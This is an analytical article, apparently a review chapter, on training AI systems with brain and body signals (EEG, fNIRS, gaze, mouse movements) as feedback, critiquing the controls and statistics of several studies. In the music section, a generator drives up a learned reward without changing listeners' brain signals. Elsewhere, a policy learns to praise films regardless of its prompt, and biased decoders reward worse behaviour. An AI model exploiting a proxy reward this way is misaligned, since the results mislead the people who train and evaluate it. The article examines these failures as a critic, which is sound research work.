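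How well this works with people is unclear. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy. The adaptation took place in simulation, where the AI adjusted faster than the systems it was compared with when a goal changed suddenly or some of the feedback was missing. A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter for robot training. A robot would do something better than the observer expected about as often as it made mistakes, both only occasionally, and the researchers would check whether the decoder classified the better actions as errors.

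## Brain and body signals as feedback for language models, generators and driving systems

A film review or a traffic scene gives an observer far more to react to than a robot arm moving the wrong way. It also gives software more to analyze. A program can judge much of a review or a scene without a human observer, so it is hard to tell what a bodily signal contributes. For example, a reward model that receives both a sentence and a reader's EEG may learn nearly everything from the sentence.

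Researchers can check whether a model uses a physiological recording by removing the recording or replacing it with random numbers. This check is important for attempts to turn EEG into text, many of which use ZuCo, a public set of EEG and eye-tracking recordings of people reading English sentences. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that models scored about as well on noise as on the real recordings, and *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) found no reliable difference between the two on either release of ZuCo. The models were good at guessing likely sentences, and the usual scoring method made this easier by giving them the correct previous words at every step.

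### Film reviews and the people who read them

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used ZuCo for a different task, training a language model to write positive film reviews. The recordings came from 12 people reading about 400 sentences from reviews (140 positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative). The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out its sentiment, but were not asked which sentences they liked.

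Harada and Oseki paired each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones and treated the positive sentence as preferred. Their decoder was a version of Llama-3-8B, an open language model, that outputs a score instead of the next word. Its input for each word was the usual numerical representation of the text, plus 840 numbers describing the reader's EEG while they looked at that word. They split the sentences into ten groups and tested each group with a decoder trained on the other nine, which gave 3,640 test pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by decoders built on the base model and on a version tuned to follow instructions.

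| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3 ± 0.6 | 79.1 ± 0.9 |
| Text and EEG | 82.9 ± 1.1 | 81.6 ± 0.5 |
| Text and random noise | 75.4 ± 2.8 | 77.4 ± 2.3 |

Guessing would score 50%. With text alone, the basic decoder scored 29.3 points above that, and adding EEG raised the score another 3.6 points, removing about a sixth of the remaining errors. The decoder scored 7.5 points higher with EEG than with noise, but this gap overstates the EEG's contribution because about half of it arose because the noise lowered the score. With only about 360 sentences to learn from, the decoder apparently couldn't learn to ignore 840 meaningless numbers per word.

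The noise control rules out the explanation that any extra input would have helped, which could not be ruled out for the EEG-to-text models on the same corpus. It does not show which property of the recordings was useful. The EEG numbers for a word come from the time the reader's eyes spent on it, and a skipped word has no such period, so the recordings may partly reveal how the reader moved through the sentence. Random numbers lack that information. A stricter control would use real EEG from a different sentence, which keeps everything typical of a recording except its link to the text.

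The size of the gain also depends on how good the text model was. Ordinary sentiment classifiers correctly classify more than 90% of clearly positive or negative sentences from the same source, although the pairs with neutral sentences are harder. The EEG may therefore have corrected some mistakes that a better-trained text model would not make. Harada and Oseki don't report a decoder that used EEG alone, so it is unknown how accurate decoding would be without the sentence.

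### Why matching human feedback proves little

The next step was to train GPT-2-large, a small and rather old language model, on the decoder's choices. Harada and Oseki used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ] )

where y₊ is the preferred text, y₋ is the other one, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. EEG does not appear anywhere in this formula. It only helps to decide which of the two texts gets the label y₊, so it can affect the policy only by changing that label. In the scheme that Donoso proposes, by contrast, the brain signal has a term and a weight of its own, and anyone can see how much it counts.

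Human ratings were available for 47 of the sentences, enough for 506 pairs. Harada and Oseki trained one policy on the human ratings of those pairs, one on labels from the decoder that used EEG, and one on labels from the decoder that used text alone, which they call AI feedback. GPT-4o judged which policy's reviews were more positive. The policy trained with EEG did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

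The text-only labels also did about as well, so the result doesn't show that brain signals can replace human judgement. If the decoders were as accurate on these 506 pairs as on the full set, the one with EEG got only about 18 more of them right than the text-only one, which is unlikely to make a visible difference to a language model. The decoder had also learned from sentiment labels that people supplied, so its labels already depended on human judgement. The experiment shows that a decoder with EEG among its inputs can supply usable labels for this task. Showing that the EEG mattered would require the policy trained with it to clearly beat the text-only policy, preferably on a task where the answer is hard to infer from the text.

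The trained model also turned negative openings into positive reviews, a tendency that grew with the number of training pairs. Harada and Oseki gave it the first ten words of negative sentences to continue. One opening was a question about whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film to make its point. The original model's continuation mentioned a Wikipedia page, while the trained model wrote "Absolutely!" and began praising what it was reviewing.

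This happened because the positive text was preferred in every correctly labelled pair. No pair rewarded a review for following from its opening or for being fair to the film, so training gave the policy no incentive to write a negative one. A perfect decoder would have had the same effect, probably more strongly. The underlying mistake was to treat recognising a sentiment as approving of it. The readers in ZuCo only had to recognise the sentiment, and a reader can see that a review is scathing and still find it accurate, useful and very funny.

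### A brain signal that decides when to stop

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of a decision that comes from the brain. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated pictures alongside their prompts and said whether they were satisfied. The resulting dataset, BLID, contains their EEG. The best decoder, a large model pretrained on other EEG recordings, distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied responses with 80.7% accuracy. It did not receive the picture or the prompt, whereas the reward models that gained nothing from EEG in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* could already read the answers.

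The 80.7% accuracy applies to fairly clear cases, because Zhang and colleagues dropped trials where a participant's two ratings of the same picture disagreed. The decoder used two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude brain activity related to moving the finger. Removing the frontal electrodes reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%, which is consistent with the decoder detecting how participants evaluated the pictures. But areas towards the back of the head that process images were also informative, so the decoder may have learned something about the pictures themselves. For example, generators often fail when a prompt asks for an exact number of objects, so a decoder could predict dissatisfaction by recognising the brain's response to a crowded picture. Testing the decoder separately on each type of prompt would show whether this matters.

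Zhang and colleagues then put the decoder in a loop:

1. A generator makes a picture, and the viewer looks at it while wearing the EEG cap.
2. If the decoder puts the probability of satisfaction at 0.5 or more, the loop stops and keeps the picture.
3. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the picture with the original request, criticises it and rewrites the prompt.
4. The generator tries again, up to five times.

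The EEG signal is used to select outputs and doesn't train any model. It indicates only whether the second model should continue, not what is wrong with the picture. If yes and no are equally likely, a perfectly accurate answer carries one bit of information, and one that is right 80.7% of the time carries about 0.3 bits. The rest of the information used in the correction comes from an AI model's analysis of the picture.

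With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that satisfied the viewer rose from 65% for the first picture to 92% after up to five rounds of prompt rewriting. With the much weaker Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3% to 28%. An automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt also rose with every generator. Zhang and colleagues did not test a loop that rewrote the prompt without EEG, so the increase in satisfaction may come almost entirely from the rewriting.

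Using the EEG might even have made some results worse. Suppose the decoder makes both kinds of error equally often, and independently from one picture to the next. A viewer who dislikes five pictures in a row then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.807⁵) of seeing the loop stop on one of them anyway. A loop that always ran all five rounds would avoid this, but it would use more computing time and would sometimes replace a good picture with a worse one. The EEG's main purpose is to prevent unnecessary rounds, and a fair test would measure how well it does so.

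Zhang and colleagues built the interface for people who can't speak or type, such as those with advanced motor neurone disease, for whom 0.3 bits may be very useful. But all ten participants were healthy, and their button presses marked which two seconds the decoder should learn from. Someone who can't press a button can't provide that marker. Timing is also a difficulty in conversation. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026), which tests whether decoders from controlled tasks carry over to speech, points out that many of them rely on knowing exactly when an event began.

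### Predicting a driver's reaction from the road

A self-driving car may need a million training steps in simulation, far more than anyone could watch. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, therefore used predictions in place of a human observer. They first recorded people driving in virtual reality with a steering wheel and pedals. The analysis excluded 12 of the 32 people recruited because of motion sickness or too little engagement. In the main scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning every four to seven seconds.

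The braking produced a P3, a positive peak in the EEG about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event. The P3 tends to be larger when the event is surprising or demanding, and here it was larger when people had to brake themselves than when software braked for them. Zhuang and colleagues split the trials evenly into strong and weak responses at a threshold of 1.7 microvolts. They then trained a small image-recognition network to predict from the road scene alone whether the response would be strong, and it was right 82% of the time.

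During training, the car's reward at each step was

r = −ŷ(s) − 100·[collision] − ω·[nearly stationary] + δ·g(s)

where s is the scene, ŷ(s) is the predicted probability of a strong response, and each square bracket equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The last term, g(s), rewards a sensible gap to the car in front, and ω and δ are weights. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, a hundred steps in scenes with ŷ close to 1 cost as much as a crash.

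At this point the reward contains no EEG. Two drivers who respond in opposite ways to the same scene produce the same ŷ, because the network leaves out everything about their reactions that the picture can't predict. It learns only which scenes generally provoked strong responses in these 20 people. This is reasonable, since an RLHF reward model summarises ratings in much the same way, but the reward can no longer reflect that a person noticed something the software missed.

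The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions. In the braking scenario, the car with the predicted brain response scored 79 ± 31, a standard reinforcement learner scored 16 ± 19, and a learner trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips scored 66 ± 39. In a left-turn scenario, the scores were 57, 45 and 49, in the same order. Zhuang and colleagues trained five models for each method. If the spreads are standard deviations over those five, the lead over the standard learner in the braking scenario is nearly four times its standard error and probably real. The lead over the car trained on human choices is 13 points with a standard error of about 22, so it could easily be chance.

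The new method completed 85 ± 43% of the route on average. Five numbers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 85 can't have a standard deviation above about 34, so the 43 is either an error or something other than a standard deviation.

Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with brains. A strong P3 probably occurred more often when the car in front was close and getting closer, and a network that learned this would be a useful danger detector even if its labels hadn't come from EEG. Simulators can calculate the time to collision exactly, so an informative comparison would train the same network on labels made from that number and give its output the same weight in the reward. Another would shuffle the EEG labels to test whether a meaningless penalty on every step also helps. Zhuang and colleagues made neither comparison.

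*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) applied the general idea earlier, training a reward function on pulse measurements related to the body's fight-or-flight response. In a simulated driving task, this reward function sped up learning and reduced collisions during it. Like the P3, the pulse signal gave a warning long before a crash.

### Music that raised only the predicted reward

*Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models* (Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) trained MusicGen, an open music generator, on predicted brain responses and went back to the listeners afterwards. The aim was to produce music that raises alpha waves, EEG rhythms of 8 to 13 cycles a second that grow stronger when people are awake and relaxed. The data came from 49 people and 43 pieces of music. Participants wore a cheap headband with a single sensor on the forehead, although alpha is most prominent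 towards the back of the head.

Each session began with a silent baseline, with eyes closed, and the reward was the relative change in alpha power,

r = (α_music − α_baseline) / α_baseline

Closing the eyes raises alpha by itself, so anyone who opened them when the music started would have lowered its score. Neupane and colleagues cut each track into seven-second clips and gave every clip the score of its whole session, so the many clips shared only 43 different scores. They then trained a reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher score.

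That model learned only a little. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.56, which corresponds to giving the correct clip a probability of about 57%. A model that always gives each clip a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. On the training data, the corresponding probability for the correct clip was 71%, a sign that the model had partly memorised the examples.

MusicGen was then trained against this model, and the predicted reward rose from −3 to about 9. By the formula used to train the reward model, that 12-point rise means odds of roughly 160,000 to 1 that a new clip would beat an old one. When people listened to both versions, alpha power fell below baseline with each. It fell somewhat less with the tuned version, but the difference was about a third of its standard error (t = 0.32, p = 0.381). If the true effect is as large as the one observed, a similar experiment would need roughly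 sixty times as many listeners for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The predicted reward rose enormously, but the measured signal hardly changed, if it changed at all. MusicGen may have learned to produce sounds that the reward model overrated, or the reward model may never have predicted alpha well. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a rising reward curve is not evidence of a change in the listener, and that the training would have looked like a success without the final test.

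### Faces and eyes

Before researchers applied EEG to language models, they had tried signals a camera can record. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used people's facial reactions to improve a model that draws sketches. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), by Cui and colleagues, learned to convert facial reactions into reward values without asking the observer for ratings. The results depend heavily on the decoder. In an offline analysis, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that software learning from poorly decoded faces did only slightly better than software learning from random feedback. When the decoder reached 79% accuracy, the software scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the same people's key presses.

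*The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland et al., 2024) used eye tracking with DPO to control the sentiment of generated text, a year before Harada and Oseki did so with EEG. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added gaze data to reward models for chatbot answers. On one set of human preferences, the accuracy of a Llama-3-8B reward model rose from 53.3% to as much as 62.4%.

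The gaze data for those answers came from software, however, not from people reading them. The software predicted from each text how long a reader would look at each word, and the reward model received these predictions along with the text. The predictions can't contain anything about a particular person's reaction, because they are calculated from text the reward model already has. They could still help by passing on what the software had learned from earlier readers about which words hold attention. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their model only with a version that had no gaze input. A version given random numbers instead of predictions might have shown how much of the gain was due to gaze. The team's largest relative improvement, 47%, was over a baseline that chose the better of two answers 41% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

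Predicted gaze can work as feedback if the goal is close to what eye movements measure. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, 2026) used predicted eye movements to steer a language model towards easier or harder text, then tracked the eyes of real readers. Reading times and the readers' own opinions both changed as intended. The alpha-wave music failed this check. But reading time measures reading difficulty fairly directly, while gaze measures preference less directly. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) predicted which of two pictures people would choose with 68% accuracy, partly because people's eyes drift towards their choice about a second before they make it.

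*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative comparison of gaze with other evidence. Chang and colleagues recorded online workers' eyes by webcam, and their mouse movements, as they read chatbot answers. Several models then predicted which of two answers a worker preferred, and the researchers used these predictions to train eight small language models. The last column shows how much this training improved the answers, which GPT-4.1-mini scored on a ten-point scale, with standard errors of about 0.05.

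| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy | Improvement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | n/a | 0.11 |

Here the readers' behaviour contributed much more than the text, which was barely better than guessing. But most of the benefit came from the mouse, which people have to move to scroll through a long answer. The summary of the results reports an accuracy of 64%, from a model that used both gaze and mouse data, and a near tripling of the improvement, from a different model that used no gaze data.

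Stated preferences did poorly, but the comparison was not quite fair because the training method gave more weight to high-confidence predictions, and a plain choice between two answers has no confidence attached. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data caused errors in the model that used both signals, especially on long answers. Adding gaze made that model's predictions of people's preferences slightly more accurate, but the language models trained on those predictions got worse, so a decoder's accuracy is not a reliable guide to its value as a reward.

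## Noise and differences between people

Two decoders with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether their mistakes are random. Random mistakes slow training down, but more recordings make up for them. If the mistakes favour a particular kind of behaviour, training moves towards that behaviour, and more recordings only make it do so more reliably. Published accuracy figures rarely distinguish between these two kinds of mistake. Many also come from decoders already trained on data from the person being tested, and accuracy is usually lower for someone new.

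### The price of random error

Suppose a decoder raises an alarm on a share h of errors and on a share f of good actions, and every alarm costs the policy one point. An error then costs h points on average and a good action costs f. Training learns from the difference, h − f. Balanced accuracy is b = (h + 1 − f)/2, so

h − f = 2b − 1

This is 1 for a perfect decoder and 0 for one that guesses.

A smaller difference takes more labels to detect. If two policies make errors on 45% and 55% of their actions, their alarm rates differ by 10 percentage points with perfect labels, but by 10 × (2b − 1) points with a real decoder of balanced accuracy b. The scatter in the observed rates is about the same in both cases and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap half as wide needs four times as many. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2b − 1)².

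| Balanced accuracy | Remaining reward difference | Labels needed, relative to a perfect decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.82 | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 0.40 | 6 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 times |

The decoders in the Bremen robot experiment, which were about 91% accurate, were therefore nearly as good as perfect ones for this purpose. Deliberate labels are noisy too. The online workers who judged maze moves by pressing a key had a balanced accuracy of 63.5%, so it would take roughly 14 times as many of their labels to match perfect ones.

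These figures are probably too low. When a robot has nearly finished learning and errs on only about 5% of its actions, false alarms add a lot of scatter to an otherwise steady error rate. The number of labels needed, compared with error-free labels, rises from 1.5 to about 3.6 times at 91% accuracy, and from 6 to about 29 times at 70%. The formula also treats every label as independent, but someone who is drowsy for ten minutes produces a run of bad labels.

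Random decoder error does not change how policies rank. A policy with error rate e triggers the decoder at a rate of f + (2b − 1)e, where f is the decoder's false-alarm rate and b is its balanced accuracy. This rate rises with e whenever b is above 50%, so with enough fresh recordings, even a decoder with 55% balanced accuracy will favour the better policy.

The recordings have to be fresh. Suppose a decoder that is right 70% of the time scores 1,000 bad outputs, each on five separate viewings. The chance that it rates a bad output as good all five times is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so two or three of them will get five good scores. A policy that trains against the stored scores can learn to produce those outputs and others like them. New recordings would reveal the mistake, but a reward model fitted to the old ones keeps it, so the policy meets the same error every time instead of a random one.

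### Errors that favour the wrong policy

Now suppose that the decoder responds partly to surprise, as error-related potentials may well do. It fires on 80% of errors, on 40% of good but unexpected actions and on 10% of ordinary good actions. These numbers are invented, but not extreme. Two policies compete:

- Policy A makes errors on 5% of its actions. Another 50% are good but unexpected, and 45% are good and ordinary. It sets off the decoder 0.05 × 80% + 0.50 × 40% + 0.45 × 10% = 28.5% of the time.
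- Policy B makes errors on 15% of its actions and never does anything unexpected. It sets off the decoder 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 10% = 20.5% of the time.

Training would select policy B over A, even though B makes three times as many errors. It would still select B if B made errors on up to 26% of its actions.

More data makes this worse. After 100 actions by each policy, the alarm counts would favour B about nine times in ten, and after 1,000 actions practically always. An ordinary calibration session would not reveal the problem, because it consists almost entirely of obvious errors and ordinary good actions. The decoder has a balanced accuracy of 85% on those, so the formula for random error would predict that training needs about twice as many labels but would otherwise work.

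Calibration can also build in an error of this kind. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, decoders for eight people reached balanced accuracies between 93% and 99.8%. But in the main experiment, participants had to press a button when they noticed an error, so brain and muscle activity from the movement accompanied errors but not correct actions. A decoder can learn to detect the press instead of the response to the error. The experiment also included recordings without a press, which are the better guide to feedback from people who only watch.

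In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) combined visual, auditory and tactile feedback, and they associate conflicting feedback with less accurate decoding. If a decoder misses more errors when sight and sound conflict, a robot trained on its output is penalised less for those errors than for clear ones. The robot might then drift towards visible errors that are accompanied by normal sounds.

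It is harder than it seems to tell from brain recordings whether a decoder's false alarms are random or systematic. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, found that in all nine of their datasets, the average EEG from false alarms resembled the EEG from correctly detected errors more than the EEG from correct actions that the decoder did not flag. They conclude that the mistakes have a physiological explanation, such as the person's brain producing something like an error response. That may be so, but a decoder that works by matching shapes would produce the same result from pure noise, because it picks out recordings that happen to look like an error response, and so their average does too. A more informative test would show the same correct actions to many people and check whether the false alarms are concentrated on a few actions, as systematic ones would be, or spread evenly.

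### Decoding a stranger

Calibrating a decoder for every rater takes time, so a company that wanted feedback from thousands of people would rather train one decoder on a few volunteers and apply it to everyone else. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, a 2026 survey, uses the term "cross-subject" for decoding signals from people whose data was not used in training.

Wyman and Hirshfield tested this under fairly demanding conditions. They trained each decoder on everyone in a dataset except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for every person. As in live use, the decoders had no calibration and no information from later in the recording, and they used only three electrodes. The best average balanced accuracy was 71% for six people reacting to feedback, 78% for another eleven reacting to feedback, and 77% for forty people reacting to their own slips. By the formula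 above, decoders with these accuracies would need three to six times as many labels as a perfect decoder.

The group of eleven comes from the Munich recordings that the two robot-arm studies reused. Ehrlich and Cheng had reported 90.6% for the cursor version, but they used more electrodes and didn't have to decode signals from people outside the training data. The rough comparison gives an idea of how much performance drops without calibration.

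Individual results varied widely around these averages. With EEGNet, the small network used in the robot-arm studies, the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 in the group of eleven people and from 0.58 to nearly 1 in the group of forty. If the decoder's scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.61 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 58% and 0.98 to about 94%. The hardest person to read in the smaller group would then have to supply about thirty times as many labels as the easiest to convey the same information.

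Many researchers hope that foundation models will fix this. An EEG foundation model is a network that first learns general patterns from thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings and then adapts to a specific task. The evidence so far is mixed, and rather disappointing for error signals. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) tested several of these models on recordings of people using a brain-controlled speller. The task was to detect whether the machine had chosen the right letter. Six earlier foundation models had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60, while a simple linear method reached 0.623. The new model's best version reached 0.636, a lead smaller than the variation between training runs. One of the earlier models reached only 0.55 even though its pretraining data included the same dataset. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.636 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 60%, the row of the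 table that requires 25 times as many labels.

Larger comparisons give a somewhat better picture. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 foundation models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks, and the foundation models did better on most of them. On the speller data, one of the stronger models reached a balanced accuracy of 69% on new people, although several others scored exactly 50%. Another model, REVE-base, reached 66% in this benchmark but an AUC of only 0.60 in *NeurDuo-EEG*. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two benchmarks prepared or divided the same recordings differently, so small differences between models on this task probably mean little.

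Chen and colleagues found that, with all the labelled data for a task, pretraining raised performance by an average of 8.2 percentage points over the same network without pretraining. With 2% of the labels, it added only 0.4 points. Pretraining therefore helped least when labels were scarce, although the main reason to use it here is to avoid needing labels. Increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours improved results on new people by about 4 points. Larger models were not consistently better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same in *EEG-FM-Compass*, and concluded that specialist models without pretraining remain competitive on many tasks.

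A person's reaction to a wrong letter is also easier to decode than their reaction to a long chatbot answer. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), responses to naturalistic material were one of the hardest categories for current foundation models to decode.

### The same problem with blood flow

The fNIRS study by Santaniello and colleagues shows how much a decoder's performance depends on whose data it is tested on. The 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, watched or controlled a robot arm and two video-game agents for two to five minutes per condition. The agents started out competent and later began to fail. Decoders classified their performance as either good or bad, or as good, mediocre or terrible. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects.

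| Decoder learned from | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that included the person | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Other people only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, plus a little of the person's own data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The third and fourth rows are averages over the six combinations of task and role. The decoders did no better than guessing on a new person, and no decoder trained on a single person worked on anyone else.

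Santaniello and colleagues report that adding a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores by 17% for two classes and 41% for three. These are relative gains from a very low base. For two classes, the scores they list for each condition give an improvement closer to 13%, from 0.49 to 0.55. If 0.55 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 55%, training would need about 100 times as many labels as with perfect feedback. The improvement is still encouraging because it required so little data from the new person, at most a minute of a two-to-five-minute recording. More calibration might help a lot, but the researchers didn't test how much.

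The high scores in the top row may also be inflated. The decoders worked on windows of five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared more than half of their data. Santaniello and colleagues don't say whether they kept neighbouring windows together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, a decoder could do well by recognising data it had seen in training. That would explain why three classes were hardly more difficult to decode than two. It would also help explain why models that predicted the size of the agent's error accounted for about 80% of the variation within the group but practically none in new people.

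Boredom may also explain some of the poor results. Participants described watching two of the agents as "boring", and a decoder has little signal to detect when a person stops paying attention. This problem could be worse for paid raters, who would watch for far longer than five minutes.

### The same person on another day

A personal decoder solves the problem only while the person's signal stays the same. *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* found accuracies of around 90% when calibration and testing were done on the same day. Accuracy was significantly lower, though still above chance, when the calibration data came from another day or from other people. A participant's accuracy on the first day also did not predict their accuracy on the second day well. A neural network was the most accurate method within a day, but a simpler linear method may have worked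 better across days, which suggests that the network had partly learned features specific to that day's recording.

Blood-flow signals also drift. *Intersession Consistency of Single-Trial Classification of the Prefrontal Response to Mental Arithmetic* tested whether a decoder could tell mental arithmetic from rest. The decoder could do this in every session when trained on data from that session, but it did significantly worse when trained on data from another. In one participant, the most useful sensor positions and time windows changed visibly between sessions.

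Drift isn't inevitable. In *Unobtrusive ambulatory EEG using a smartphone and flexible printed electrodes*, ten people wore electrodes around the ear. A decoder trained on their morning recordings to detect target sounds was right 70% of the time in the morning and 71% in the afternoon. A few hours may be too short for much to change. Putting a cap back on the next day shifts the electrodes slightly and changes their contact with the skin, and how the wearer slept can also affect the signal.

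Responses can also fade within a session, as people tire or get used to the stimuli. *An auditory brain-computer interface to detect changes in sound pressure level* compared the two halves of its sessions. With two target sounds, the average response fell from 9.9 to 4.0 microvolts and decoding accuracy dropped by about ten points. With one target sound, the decline was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study measured responses to sounds, so it shows that responses can fade but not whether responses to errors do.

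Fading matters more for training than for most other uses, because a policy's later attempts are judged with a weaker signal than its earlier ones. Suppose a robot learns nothing and makes errors on 20% of its actions throughout a session. The decoder catches 80% of the errors at the start but only 60% by the end, with false alarms on 10% of good actions throughout. The alarm rate falls from 24% to 20%, and anyone who assumed the decoder still caught 80% of errors would conclude that the robot's error rate had dropped to about 14%. Having the robot make deliberate errors at regular intervals would reveal the problem, because the decoder would catch fewer of them by the end.

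Movement also adds errors. A blink can be dozens of times as large as an error-related potential at the electrodes near the eyes, and jaw and neck muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps with the EEG. Filters remove much of this. The rest would do limited harm if people blinked at random, but they tend to blink at natural breaks, such as the end of a movement or a scene, so a policy could change the decoder's output through timing alone. Dry electrodes are more convenient because they need no gel, but *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* found that they seemed more susceptible to noise than wet ones. With either type, two of the participants had responses that were hard to see in individual trials.

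### Whose reactions count

A pooled decoder gives more weight to people whose reactions it decodes more accurately, even if no one intends it, whereas every rater's button click counts equally. A person's reactions move the average reward in proportion to 2b − 1, where b is the decoder's balanced accuracy for that person. In Wyman and Hirshfield's group of eleven, the easiest person to decode, at 94%, would have had a weight of about 0.87, and the hardest, at 58%, about 0.15, a nearly sixfold difference in influence.

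Unequal weights that are unrelated to people's preferences do little harm beyond wasting data, much like random error. They do more harm when the people who are hard to read also have different preferences. Suppose 60 out of 100 users react badly to style X and the other 40 to style Y. The decoder is right 60% of the time for the majority and 90% for the minority, for both good and bad reactions. It then registers a bad reaction to style X in 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40% of cases, and to style Y in 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 60%. Training therefore favors X, which most users dislike, and more data from the same people won't change the outcome.

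A pooled decoder can miss someone's reactions because the response is weak or hidden by noise. It can also miss a strong response that comes later than other people's or has an unusual shape, because it has learned the average response. A decoder trained on that person would detect it. One of the eleven participants scored about 0.6 with all five of the methods that Wyman and Hirshfield compared. All five had learned only from other people, so this participant's response may have been weak or noisy, or it may have been strong but different from the average.

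Whether a person's signals are usable can also depend on the software. For one of the forty people in the larger group, EEGNet had an AUC of 0.80, while an established statistical method had 0.51, barely better than guessing. For another person, the statistical method scored 0.40. This may have been bad luck, but a decoder that is truly worse than guessing tends to reward the AI for behavior the person disapproves of.

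Missed reactions seem to vary more between people than false alarms do. In the tactile experiment, the decoder missed 11% of one participant's errors and none of another's, while false alarms stayed below 2% for everyone. In the Bremen experiment, missed errors also harmed learning more than false alarms did. Using a single threshold for everyone widens the differences between people, because the decoder misses more reactions from those whose responses are smaller. Wyman and Hirshfield used one fixed threshold and acknowledge that it was not the best choice for new people.

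Some of the differences between people are also differences between social groups. Scalp electrodes have to touch the skin, which is harder under thick or tightly curled hair, and both hair and darker skin absorb some of the light that fNIRS and optical pulse sensors rely on. Age and health can matter too. Psychologists have often found that people with anxiety disorders show stronger responses to their own errors. If the same holds when people watch a machine, an anxious person's objections would count for more than a calm person's, regardless of their merit. However, the study of stroke patients found no link between decoding accuracy and the severity of a patient's impairment, so someone's condition isn't a safe guide to whether a decoder will work for them.

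Nobody has measured these effects well. Wyman and Hirshfield point out that a sample of forty people is too small to show how their decoders perform for patients or underrepresented groups, and most experiments in this field are smaller. Ordinary raters aren't a representative sample either, but a company can count how many come from each group and reweight their answers. Reweighting a decoder's output requires knowing how accurate the decoder is for each person.

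If those accuracies are known, dividing each person's signal by their own 2b − 1 restores equal weight, but it also amplifies noise. For someone at 60%, it multiplies the signal by 5 and the variance of the noise by 25, so that person has to give far more feedback for the system to learn their judgments as reliably. The correction can't help someone whom the decoder reads no better than chance, because 2b − 1 is then zero. Interfaces that people control by imagining movements have long failed for a minority of users, often estimated at 15% to 30%. It is unclear whether the share is similar for passive error signals, but people whose signals couldn't be decoded would have no influence on what a system learned if it relied on those signals alone, and the reward wouldn't show that they were missing.

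## What polygraph studies show about reading a mental state from the body

The polygraph is the longest-running attempt to read a mental state from involuntary responses. Psychologists were linking blood pressure to lying by 1917, and police forces and security agencies have since tested far more people this way than have ever worn a sensor to train an AI. Lying is a different state from disapproval, but detecting either one this way means inferring what is in a person's mind from a recording of their body. The fullest assessment of the evidence is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote with security screening in mind.

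### One instrument, two tests

A polygraph usually records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while a person answers questions. Examiners compare the person's responses to different questions, because people vary too much in how strongly they react for a single reading to mean anything. They don't claim that the polygraph measures lying directly. The two main tests differ in which questions examiners compare and what they infer from the difference.

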